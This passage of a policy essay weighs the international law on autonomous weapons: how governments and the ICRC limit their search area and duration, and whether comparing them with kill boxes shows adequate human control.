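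Suppose that at noon a land commander launches ten single-warhead munitions beside a main road to attack supply trucks until six. Their target profile is the shape and heat of a medium-sized truck. The enemy uses both army trucks and requisitioned civilian ones. Traders, farmers and families leaving a nearby town use the same road.

On the ICRC's account, the commander breaks the law when activating the weapon, because civilian lorries could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The paper warns of nearly the same case, in which a weapon meant to hit utility trucks repurposed by soldiers strikes similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The six-hour duration adds to the problem, because soldiers may return a lorry to its owner during that time and the families may all leave at three.

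Schmitt and Thurnher reach much the same result by applying a standard of reasonableness. They give a road with mixed military and civilian traffic as an example of a place where a weapon's inability to distinguish between the two bears on whether its use is lawful. This weapon also fails Jensen's test, because it cannot apply the rules itself and nobody can apply them in advance to lorries that have not yet appeared.

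Wood's approach could allow some attacks that the ICRC's would rule out. Suppose the staff expects the ten munitions to destroy six enemy trucks and four civilian lorries carrying two people each. If an enemy offensive depended on the trucks, and no more discriminate weapon was available, Wood would ask whether eight civilian deaths were excessive. States that assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole could compare those deaths with the value of stopping the offensive. On the ICRC's view, the attack is already indiscriminate, so there is no need to make that comparison.

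| Position | Who must judge, and when | Likely result for the radars | Likely result for the trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | The user, at activation, for every foreseeable strike | Lawful if the sea stays empty and the profile excludes other ships | Indiscriminate, whatever the advantage |
| Schmitt and Thurnher | A reasonable commander, at launch; software may apply limits that people have set | Lawful on the same facts | Unlawful unless the weapon can reliably tell the lorries apart |
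| Jensen | A person, or a machine that can apply the rules; those who order its use stay responsible | Lawful on the same facts | Unlawful with this weapon |
| Wood | The person who deploys the weapon, for that deployment | Lawful on the same facts | Possibly lawful if the need is great, no better weapon is available and the harm is not excessive |
| States that assess advantage as a whole | Their position does not settle this | No practical difference | The value of hitting enemy trucks may rise, but civilian lorries remain protected |

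Even on Wood's approach, the commander would have to rule out the alternatives to an autonomous weapon. The pilots of two fighters in a kill box over the same road could look at each lorry before attacking, and so could an operator using a munition with a camera and a radio link. The ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse failing to take a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise consider an autonomous weapon unlawful if one under human control would cause less civilian harm, be at least as likely to succeed and pose no significant risk to its operator. The commander would need a good reason, such as heavy jamming or strong air defences, for not using either the fighters or the operator-controlled munition.

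The same weapons would give different results in a different place or period. A radar-seeking weapon with a loosely defined target profile would be hard to justify for six hours beside a busy port. A truck-seeking weapon would be much easier to justify for ten minutes over a desert track, if drone footage had just shown an army convoy driving on to it and no other vehicle within the weapon's reach.

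## What limits on area and time do governments require or propose?

Most governments accept that there should be limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, but few have bound themselves to specific ones. The clearest limits already in force are in an American policy on weapons in general and in treaties on mines, though only the treaties specify a length of time.

### The Pentagon's directive

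The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

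Suppose a loitering munition is searching the ten-mile square in Iraq, which closes at four. At one minute to four, it detects a tank three minutes away. Under this clause, it must abandon the attack or contact its operator. If jamming has cut the radio link, it must abandon the attack. The munition therefore needs a clock and a position estimate that work without the link.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander could have the munition search a whole province for six hours and still satisfy the clause, because it only requires the weapon to stay within the limits the commander sets. Other rules govern whether those limits are sensible, including the law of war and the directive's general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It requires a senior official to oversee the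 setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the Pentagon may have unpublished figures.

The original 2012 directive mentioned only a timeframe, and the Pentagon added the geographic area in 2023. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon can need a new review if a force plans to use it somewhere substantially different, so approval for open desert might not extend to a city. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects are exempt from these reviews.

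Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, and the boundary of that category is unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft saw it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The article questions whether the original human judgement still covers a search for individual tanks, even inside a bounded area. After 20 minutes at 40 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within about 560 square kilometres, an area larger than the ten-mile square. If the Pentagon still counted the scattered tanks as one selected group, a weapon could search for them without the senior review.

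Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. One weakness is that the Pentagon can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December.

The 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons that pass the review, and it does not require a human operator in the loop. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Senate's defence bill for 2026 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but NOTUS notes that it does not define the phrase.

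### Mines

The directive does not apply to mines, although a mine also strikes without anyone choosing the particular target. Governments regulate mines far more exactly. Under a Hague convention of 1907, an unanchored naval contact mine must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.

The main rules for landmines are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand must either use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, to the standards set out below, or mark the edge of the area, watch it, and use fences or other means to keep civilians out. Warning signs must be at least 15 centimetres square, or triangles of at least 28 by 20 centimetres, and a civilian approaching from any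 side must be able to see one.

Mines that throw fragments in one direction are an exception. Soldiers may use them for up to 72 hours without marking or fencing if the mines are right beside the unit that laid them and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out.

Nobody can quickly fence mines that aircraft or artillery have scattered, so the Protocol limits their lifetime instead:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
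- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The second figure depends on a backup, usually a battery that runs flat and leaves the mine unable to fire. If an army scattered 10,000 mines that only just met the standard, 1,000 would remain after a month. The backup would have to disable at least 990 of those so that no more than ten still worked after four months.

An army laying mines by hand can thus control either the area or the time. The United States, Russia, Britain and China are parties to the Protocol, so they have accepted numerical limits on a simple kind of autonomous weapon.

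### Why many states banned anti-personnel mines

A year after governments agreed the Protocol, many of them adopted the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states thought restrictions did not do enough to address the mines' indiscriminate effects.

The restrictions had several weaknesses. Fences need soldiers to maintain them, and an army that retreats leaves its fences behind. Villagers may take the posts and wire. The Protocol still allowed mines that lasted for decades, as long as they were inside a guarded area, and governments could delay meeting the self-destruction standard for up to nine years. Even a mine that reliably destroys itself after 30 days can kill a child on the second day, because children can set it off as well as soldiers. A ban is also easier to enforce, because any use breaks it and nobody has to establish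 whether there was a fence at the time.

The ban on anti-personnel mines covers only mines that a person sets off, and anti-vehicle mines remain lawful. The ICRC credits the ban with a vast decrease in casualties. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, since the states with the most advanced weapons may not join.

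### The ICRC's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that would likewise ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The treaty would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people. The table shows the limits the ICRC proposes for the remaining weapons.

| Subject | Proposed limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Only military objectives by nature | A warship's radar qualifies, but a civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned does not |
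| Duration and area | Limits on both, with no figures | The user of a loitering munition would have to confine its search |
| Scale | Limits that include the number of engagements | A commander could not get round the limits on one munition by launching fifty |
| Situation | Only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | A weapon could not hunt army trucks on a road that families also use, even for ten minutes |
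| Supervision | As far as feasible, a person who can supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time | A weapon without a radio link would have to destroy or neutralise itself |

The limit on the situation is the strictest of these. If users obeyed it perfectly, a weapon searching a large area would do little harm to civilians. Limits on area and time are still needed because civilians may later enter an empty area.

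The limit on the situation also goes further than the ICRC's critics think the law requires. The law of war allows some incidental harm to civilians if it is not excessive, so a government could object that the proposal would forbid lawful attacks. The ICRC replies that states have also used treaties to restrict weapons with lawful uses when the risk to people outweighed the military benefit.

The paper is not entirely clear about how many of these limits would be compulsory. Its summary presents all of them as requirements, but its detailed recommendation calls for "a combination of" them. A reluctant government could read that as permission to choose among them, for example by accepting a time limit but rejecting the limit on targets.

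### The Geneva negotiations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly at the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In May 2023 it agreed that states should "when necessary" limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The chair's 2024 and 2025 drafts kept similar limits and linked them to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

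The limits cover almost the same subjects as the ICRC's proposal, but the obligation is much weaker because "when necessary" lets each state decide whether its own weapons need a limit.

| Text | Legal force | Area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Binding on its parties | Marked, guarded and fenced for hand-laid anti-personnel mines that do not meet the self-destruction standard; no maximum size | 30 and 120 days for scattered anti-personnel mines, with permitted failure rates |
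| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can change it | What the commander and operator intend | What the commander and operator intend |
| Geneva expert group (2023) | Agreed but not binding | A limit "when necessary" | A limit "when necessary" |
| ICRC proposal | None unless states adopt it | A compulsory limit, with no figure | A compulsory limit, with no figure |

Governments mainly disagree over whether the limits should be legally binding. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the United States favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service. One reason for American caution is competition. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, says the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural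 objections. It also cited an earlier paper in which it called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

Britain has been closer to the United States than to supporters of a treaty. In 2023 it joined the United States and several other allies in proposing draft articles based on existing law. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a British policy of November 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy mentions "meaningful human control" but would achieve it through "context-appropriate human involvement", wording that would allow a small human role in some attacks.

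China has supported a narrow ban. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal weapons that run without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the conditions and targets, and can learn beyond what people expect. A munition with a working abort command or a reliable timer would probably fall outside that description. The ban could therefore still allow most weapons in current use, with no limit on their area or duration.

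Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of the states open to negotiating might reject strict limits once they saw the wording. The Cove reports that 42 states jointly called for meaningful human control in September 2025.

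The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented consensus among the 128 parties. Instead, the conference told the expert group to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

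Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots said the mandate had been diluted. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president had asked states to finish negotiating by 2026, a deadline that states missed. The experts must now produce an instrument, but states that resist binding limits can still insist on a voluntary one. Supporters of binding limits could also negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the mine ban, though probably without the major military powers.

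### Should a treaty fix a number?

None of these texts sets a maximum search area, and only the mine treaties give specific time limits. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Searching shells such as BONUS, which carry two submunitions, meet these conditions. The limit on submunitions applies to each shell, so a battery can still fire any number of shells.

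The argument for a numerical limit is that people can check it. An inspector could test whether a munition shuts down after an hour, but could hardly test whether it operates for an "appropriate" time. A fixed limit would also help a junior officer resist a superior who wanted to extend a search.

The argument against a fixed time limit is that the same limit carries very different risks in different places. A one-hour maximum would forbid a six-hour search for warships over an empty ocean but allow a 50-minute search beside a market, unless another rule prevented it. The ICRC intends new limits to add to existing law, so the search beside the market could still be unlawful, but commanders might come to treat any search under an hour as permitted. An enemy who knew the limit could also switch off its radars until the time ran out.

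The figures in mine law mostly avoid this problem because they measure how reliably a mine stops working. Negotiators could similarly let commanders choose the area and hours for an autonomous weapon to suit the place, within the law, and use the treaty to cap the rate at which weapons stay armed outside those limits. Commanders could still choose a bad area, so the treaty would also need a rule like the ICRC's on situations of use.

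Proving such a rate could be difficult. If the maximum were one failure in 1,000, as for scattered mines after 120 days, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its weapon met the standard. It could test a timer 3,000 times on a bench, but flying 3,000 munitions through realistic jamming would cost far more, so negotiators might have to accept a higher maximum failure rate for area limits than for time limits.

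## Does the comparison between kill boxes and autonomous weapons hold?

A manufacturer might prove that its weapon stays inside its area and shuts down on time, and critics could still object that no person controls what it hits. Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer by comparing the weapon with a kill box:

1. Armed forces treat attacks in a kill box as being under adequate human control.
2. The commander who opens the box approves an area and a period, not each target.
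3. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a bounded area for a set time also approves an area and a period, not each target.
4. An autonomous weapon used in this way can therefore be under adequate human control too.

The conclusion follows only if control in a kill box is adequate because of the commander's approval. If it is adequate because a crew looks at the trucks, the fact that a commander gives approval in both cases doesn't support the conclusion.

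### Who supports the comparison?

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start from how armed forces already fight. They consider control meaningful if people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers must also have built and tested the weapon so that trained operators can control it. Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on does not control it, because they know nothing about the consequences.

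Horowitz and Scharre reject definitions of human control that would rule out weapons nobody objects to. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fired without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They consider a fighter pilot to be in control even when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, which means relying entirely on sensors and computers.

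Horowitz and Scharre support the more general claim that control can be adequate without a last look or a recall, though they never mention kill boxes. They leave open whether people must exercise control when they write the rules of engagement, when they order a particular attack or when they design the weapon. Whether the comparison holds depends on the answer.

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, uses "kill box" in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) to mean the area a weapon searches, not the measure that commanders open to aircraft. He proposes that human judgement is sufficient if a person has deliberately decided on a lawful attack and the weapon's choice of target follows directly from that decision. The weapon may then finish the attack alone, within limits that include space and time. Work argues that supervising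 every step would be impractical. For example, the American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions that each pick out a vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators.

In that example, however, a person has already selected a specific group of vehicles, and the submunitions normally cover an area of only about 460 by 150 metres. Work's history of weapons that search more widely is less encouraging. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to hunt for hidden missile launchers across 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), less than half the ten-mile square. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

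Britain had a similar experience with Brimstone, an air-launched missile that could search a designated area for vehicles. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow crews to use it that way, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force ordered a modification that let them select the target with a laser. Armed forces familiar with kill boxes did not treat a weapon searching for targets in one as equivalent to a crew doing the same.

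The best factual support comes from Merel Ekelhof, who spoke with more than 50 practitioners about how armed forces select targets. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof points out that the F-16 pilot in the scenario Jensen cites, who bombs an unseen target through cloud, neither gathers intelligence nor does legal analysis. For targets that arise during a flight, the briefing before take-off may contain only a time and the coordinates of an area.

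Ekelhof concludes that it may be better to ask whether the armed force as a whole controls the critical decisions than whether the pilot controls the bomb, because many people are involved in setting objectives, approving targets and estimating civilian harm. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof likewise argues that any analysis of human control should begin with targeting practice.

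A pilot who takes off with only an area and a time is in much the same position as a crew flying to a kill box, though Ekelhof does not use that term. But after the briefing, somebody describes the target by radio or the crew finds it, and Ekelhof notes that the pilot's part in keeping such attacks lawful may be very different from the bomber's in the cloud. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, also gives a reason for caution, because it treats the spread of agency across people and machines as a source of basic legal and ethical problems.

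*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch advisory councils on international affairs (AIV) and international law (CAVV), develops a similar idea. It distinguishes a "narrow loop", selecting and attacking a specific target, from a "wider loop" that also includes setting objectives, choosing weapons and planning the attack. An autonomous weapon removes people from the narrow loop, but people still decide its target type, area and period. The councils define an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop after launch, so in their view a weapon that can't be recalled can still be under human control.

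The councils require the commander to know how likely the weapon is to misinterpret its sensor data and whether its settings could allow it to attack false targets, because the decisive choice is made earlier, when the weapon is activated.

The Dutch government adopted the idea of the wider loop in March 2016. GroenLinks, a green party, said the government should insist on control at least "on the loop", with a person able to intervene. In 2021 the government still held that people must always be in the wider loop. AIV/CAVV's update, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), spreads control further, from the developer to the operational commander, and says it should come earlier in the process the more autonomous the weapon is.

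Moving control earlier leaves it with people who know less about the circumstances of each strike. A developer can decide how closely a truck must match the target profile, and a minister can confine the weapon to the sea, but neither can know who will be on a particular road at a given time.

### The person inside the box

The word "approves" means something different in each case. The commander who opens a kill box gives only a coordination clearance and leaves the judgement about the trucks to the crew. The commander who launches an autonomous weapon approves strikes on whatever matches the target profile, so the approval has to include that judgement.

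*Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, the British campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", defines the weapons it is concerned about as those where the people who decide on an attack do not set the specific times and places at which force is applied. The commander of a kill box does not set them either, but the pilot does.

In their briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) divide military action into strategic, operational and tactical levels, and argue that the law requires human judgement at the tactical level, for each individual attack. In their view, orders from higher levels are not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next until a person has judged the next one and ordered it.

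For a kill box, this means the component commander's decision could not count as sufficient control, but the crew's could. Roff and Moyes fear that technology will widen the meaning of "attack" until one decision covers strikes across a whole region. They accept that one attack may include several targets, but do not say how close together those targets must be. Their argument therefore rules out a two-hour search of 343 square kilometres more clearly than a short search of one field, which a tactical commander might reasonably judge to be a single attack.

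Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, give the person three roles: to stop a malfunction from killing civilians, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. They accept the wider loop, within limits, for planned attacks on objectives that people have already located. They think it is largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, because conditions may change after the commander activates the weapon. Kill boxes exist mainly for targets of opportunity, so this objection applies directly to the comparison.

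They also rank control on five levels. At the first, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a person vetoes it, and at the fifth, it attacks with no further human involvement. A crew that searches a kill box and chooses which trucks to attack is at the first level, and an unsupervised weapon searching the same box is at the fifth.

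Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the two highest levels of human control by default and let states agree on exceptions. For example, states could agree that a human veto is enough for systems that only shoot down incoming rockets. The rule would forbid the original Harpy unless states exempted it. This is strict, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person from the decision.

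In *Defending the Boundary*, published by the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, Brehm (2017) argues that people must bound every attack in space and time and also exercise "active and constant" control over it, meaning continuous or at least frequent, periodic control. The boundary is meant to let people notice changed circumstances and adjust the attack in time. On this account, limits on area and time make control possible but do not replace it. Outside the conduct of hostilities, for example in policing, Brehm would require a person to be continuously and personally engaged in every use of force.

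A searching shell that acts for a few seconds might pass Brehm's test, because circumstances have little time to change. A Harpy without a working link could not pass it during a nine-hour flight, no matter how precisely its boundary was drawn.

The table applies each account to the ten-mile square. Most of these authors do not discuss kill boxes, so the last two columns are inferences from their general positions.

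| Account | What control requires | Crew in the kill box | Unsupervised weapon searching the same box for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed decisions, enough information to act lawfully, a controllable weapon | Adequate if the crew can identify its targets | Possible if the commander knows enough beforehand |
| Work | A deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack, within set bounds | Adequate | Possible, with the same need for information |
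| Ekelhof | Control spread through the targeting process | Adequate if the whole process works | Depends on what the rest of the process can judge |
| AIV/CAVV (2015) | Human decisions in the wider loop | Adequate | Possible if the commander understands the risks |
| Roff and Moyes | Human legal judgement on each attack, at the tactical level | Adequate, because of the crew | Inadequate if the search covers more than one attack |
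| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A person who can prevent errors, answer for them and make the moral decision | Adequate | Inadequate unless states agree an exception |
| Brehm | Bounds on each attack, plus active and constant control | Adequate if the crew keeps watching | Inadequate |

The accounts agree about the crew but not about the autonomous weapon. Even the permissive accounts set conditions about information, so none treats a boundary alone as sufficient.

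### Can the comparison survive without the crew?

A defender of the comparison could accept that the crew matters and compare the autonomous weapon with the crew instead of with the kill box's boundary. The commander of a kill box lets a pilot choose the target, though the commander cannot watch the pilot. The defender could argue that the commander may likewise leave that choice to software that has passed its tests.

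A commander who delegates to a pilot gives the duty to another person, who must obey the law, can refuse an order and can stand trial, none of which is true of software. Work himself holds that people cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines under any circumstances. With an autonomous weapon, the duty therefore stays with the commander, who must meet it before launch and with less information than a pilot would have had.

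Another reply is that accepted weapons are often used without anyone looking at the target just before the strike. Gunners fire at coordinates they cannot see, and anti-radiation missiles home in on a radar without anyone checking what is beside it. This disproves the claim that such a look is always required. But unobserved artillery fire usually relies on someone having looked at a particular object earlier. A crew may fire an anti-radiation missile without even that earlier look, towards a place where they only expect a radar to switch on, but the missile seeks a narrow class of target and its flight is short.

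These weapons are better precedents than the kill box, but they support a narrower conclusion. People accept strikes without a last look at the target when someone has recently identified it, or when it is distinctive and the weapon has little time to search. A loitering munition that spends two hours looking for trucks meets neither condition. Some precedents also count against autonomous weapons, since mines lack a last look too and most states have banned the anti-personnel kind.

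Existing practice may also be wrong. If unobserved fire into a free-fire area and an autonomous search carry the same risk to civilians, one could conclude that both need tighter limits. Roff and Moyes list as an open question how far present practice should shape future expectations.

A third reply is that little is lost when an autonomous weapon removes the crew's last look at the target, if that look is often worthless. The F-16 pilots of 1991 bombed empty shelters, and the pilots who attacked a British patrol in 2003 saw its orange panels but mistook them for missile launchers.

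This reply weakens the comparison it is meant to defend. The argument assumes that control in a kill box is adequate. The more often crews bomb without being able to identify anything, the weaker that assumption becomes, and the less a weapon's resemblance to a kill box helps to justify it. A crew with a poor view can also still prevent some wrong strikes. In the earlier model, a crew that caught only half of the weapon's errors cut the chance of a wrong strike from 33% to 18%. And a crew that sees only cloud can return without bombing, whereas a munition will hold fire only for reasons that its designers foresaw.

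The last reply is that machines may make fewer mistakes. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused, and people made most of the misidentifications. He expects artificial intelligence to reduce such errors.

That would be a strong reason to use a machine, but the figures are not evidence that a machine would do better. People made most of the identifications in Afghanistan, so they would have made most of the errors even if they were very accurate. A useful comparison would give error rates for crews and weapons identifying the same vehicles on the same roads, along with the number of vehicles each examines. A munition that misidentified vehicles half as often as a pilot, but examined three times as many, would make 50% more mistakes.

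Research also suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented the Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air 655. This supports giving a crew better information, which does not require removing the crew. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that systems based on machine learning can make bizarre errors that a person would easily notice, so a person and a machine together may do better than either alone. If reliable figures one day showed that the machine performed better, they would justify its use directly, without the comparison with a kill box.

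### Controls on the weapon, the place and the supervision

The kill box comparison leaves a practical problem: what could do the crew's work if the crew is not there? The most detailed scheme for answering it comes from a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort the available measures into three types:

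- Controls on the weapon limit its target type, area, duration and effects. They include fail-safe mechanisms that make it stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its limits.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians and other protected people out, for example through an exclusion zone at sea or through fences and warnings on land.
- Controls through human supervision let a person watch the weapon, veto its choices, abort the attack or switch it off.

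Together, these measures must give the user reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in a specific attack. The user must also exercise judgement and intent over the use of force. The limits on area and time that the weapon shares with a kill box are only part of the first type of control.

In June 2019 the two organisations tested the scheme at a workshop in Stockholm, using fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of controls suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most foreseeable uses need all three types of control. Where one type is weak, the others must be stricter. If hills hide part of the search area, for example, the user might need a narrower target profile or a shorter flight.

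They think weapons that attack objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, where the other controls give the user enough certainty that civilians are not at risk. For weapons that attack people, they think a person would probably have to supervise or control the weapon in every case, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment, and limits on area and time cannot account for that.

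Boulanin and colleagues accept that armed forces spread control among many people, as Ekelhof found, but they insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace controls at the point of use. Even if a developer designs a weapon well and a minister sets good policy, someone must still judge whether to use that weapon in a particular area at a particular time.

A human supervisor can also lack real control over a weapon. When an operator approves whatever the computer proposes, Boulanin and colleagues describe the system as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Operators also become less attentive during a long watch. The weapon can take from milliseconds to minutes to respond to an operator's decision, and a veto may be too late if it arrives after a munition has begun its dive.

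### Which combinations could replace the crew?

A crew in a kill box does several jobs, and a measure that replaces the crew in one job may not replace it in another. The table lists these jobs separately, using the SIPRI–ICRC scheme.

| What the crew does | What might replace it | When the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tells military objects from civilian ones | A target profile that hardly any civilian object matches | Soldiers and civilians use the same kind of vehicle |
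| Notices people who have just arrived | An exclusion zone, or a search that ends minutes after someone last looked | The roads are open or the search is long |
| Weighs civilian harm against the value of the target | A place where the expected civilian harm is close to nil | Civilians live or travel nearby |
| Breaks off when something unexpected happens | A supervisor with a live picture and time to act | Jamming cuts the link, or the attack is too fast |
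| Answers for the particular strike | A commander who could foresee the strikes the weapon might make | The commander did not understand the weapon or the area |

Suppose artillery fires at ten enemy tanks crossing an empty plain while a drone operator watches. The operator has identified the tanks and can see that no civilians are near. Each shell releases submunitions that search a small patch of ground for a few seconds and select a tank to hit. Which tank they select makes no legal or moral difference. Together, the operator and the submunitions do nearly everything a crew would do, largely because the operator has made the final check.

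A loitering munition searching the ten-mile square for tanks is harder to justify. Its target profile is fairly narrow and its area and period are fixed, but tractors work in the fields and the roads are open. The square's perimeter is about 74 kilometres, so troops could hardly fence or guard it, and some civilians live inside. The commander could choose a much smaller and emptier area, or wait for a recent sighting. Otherwise, a supervisor would need to be able to see each target in time to stop the attack.

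If the enemy can jam the link, supervision needs a fail-safe. A munition that abandons its attack whenever it loses contact is supervised for as long as it can strike, except perhaps in the final seconds of its dive. But the enemy could then stop it with a jammer, which the commander may find unacceptable. If the munition instead continues without the link, the controls on the weapon and the environment have to be enough on their own, and in this square they are not.

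There are even fewer options for attacking supply lorries on a road that civilians also use. Shortening the munition's flight would not help, because it cannot distinguish a requisitioned lorry from a civilian one. Someone would have to examine each lorry and approve each strike, and under the SIPRI–ICRC scheme a munition used that way is remote-controlled rather than autonomous.
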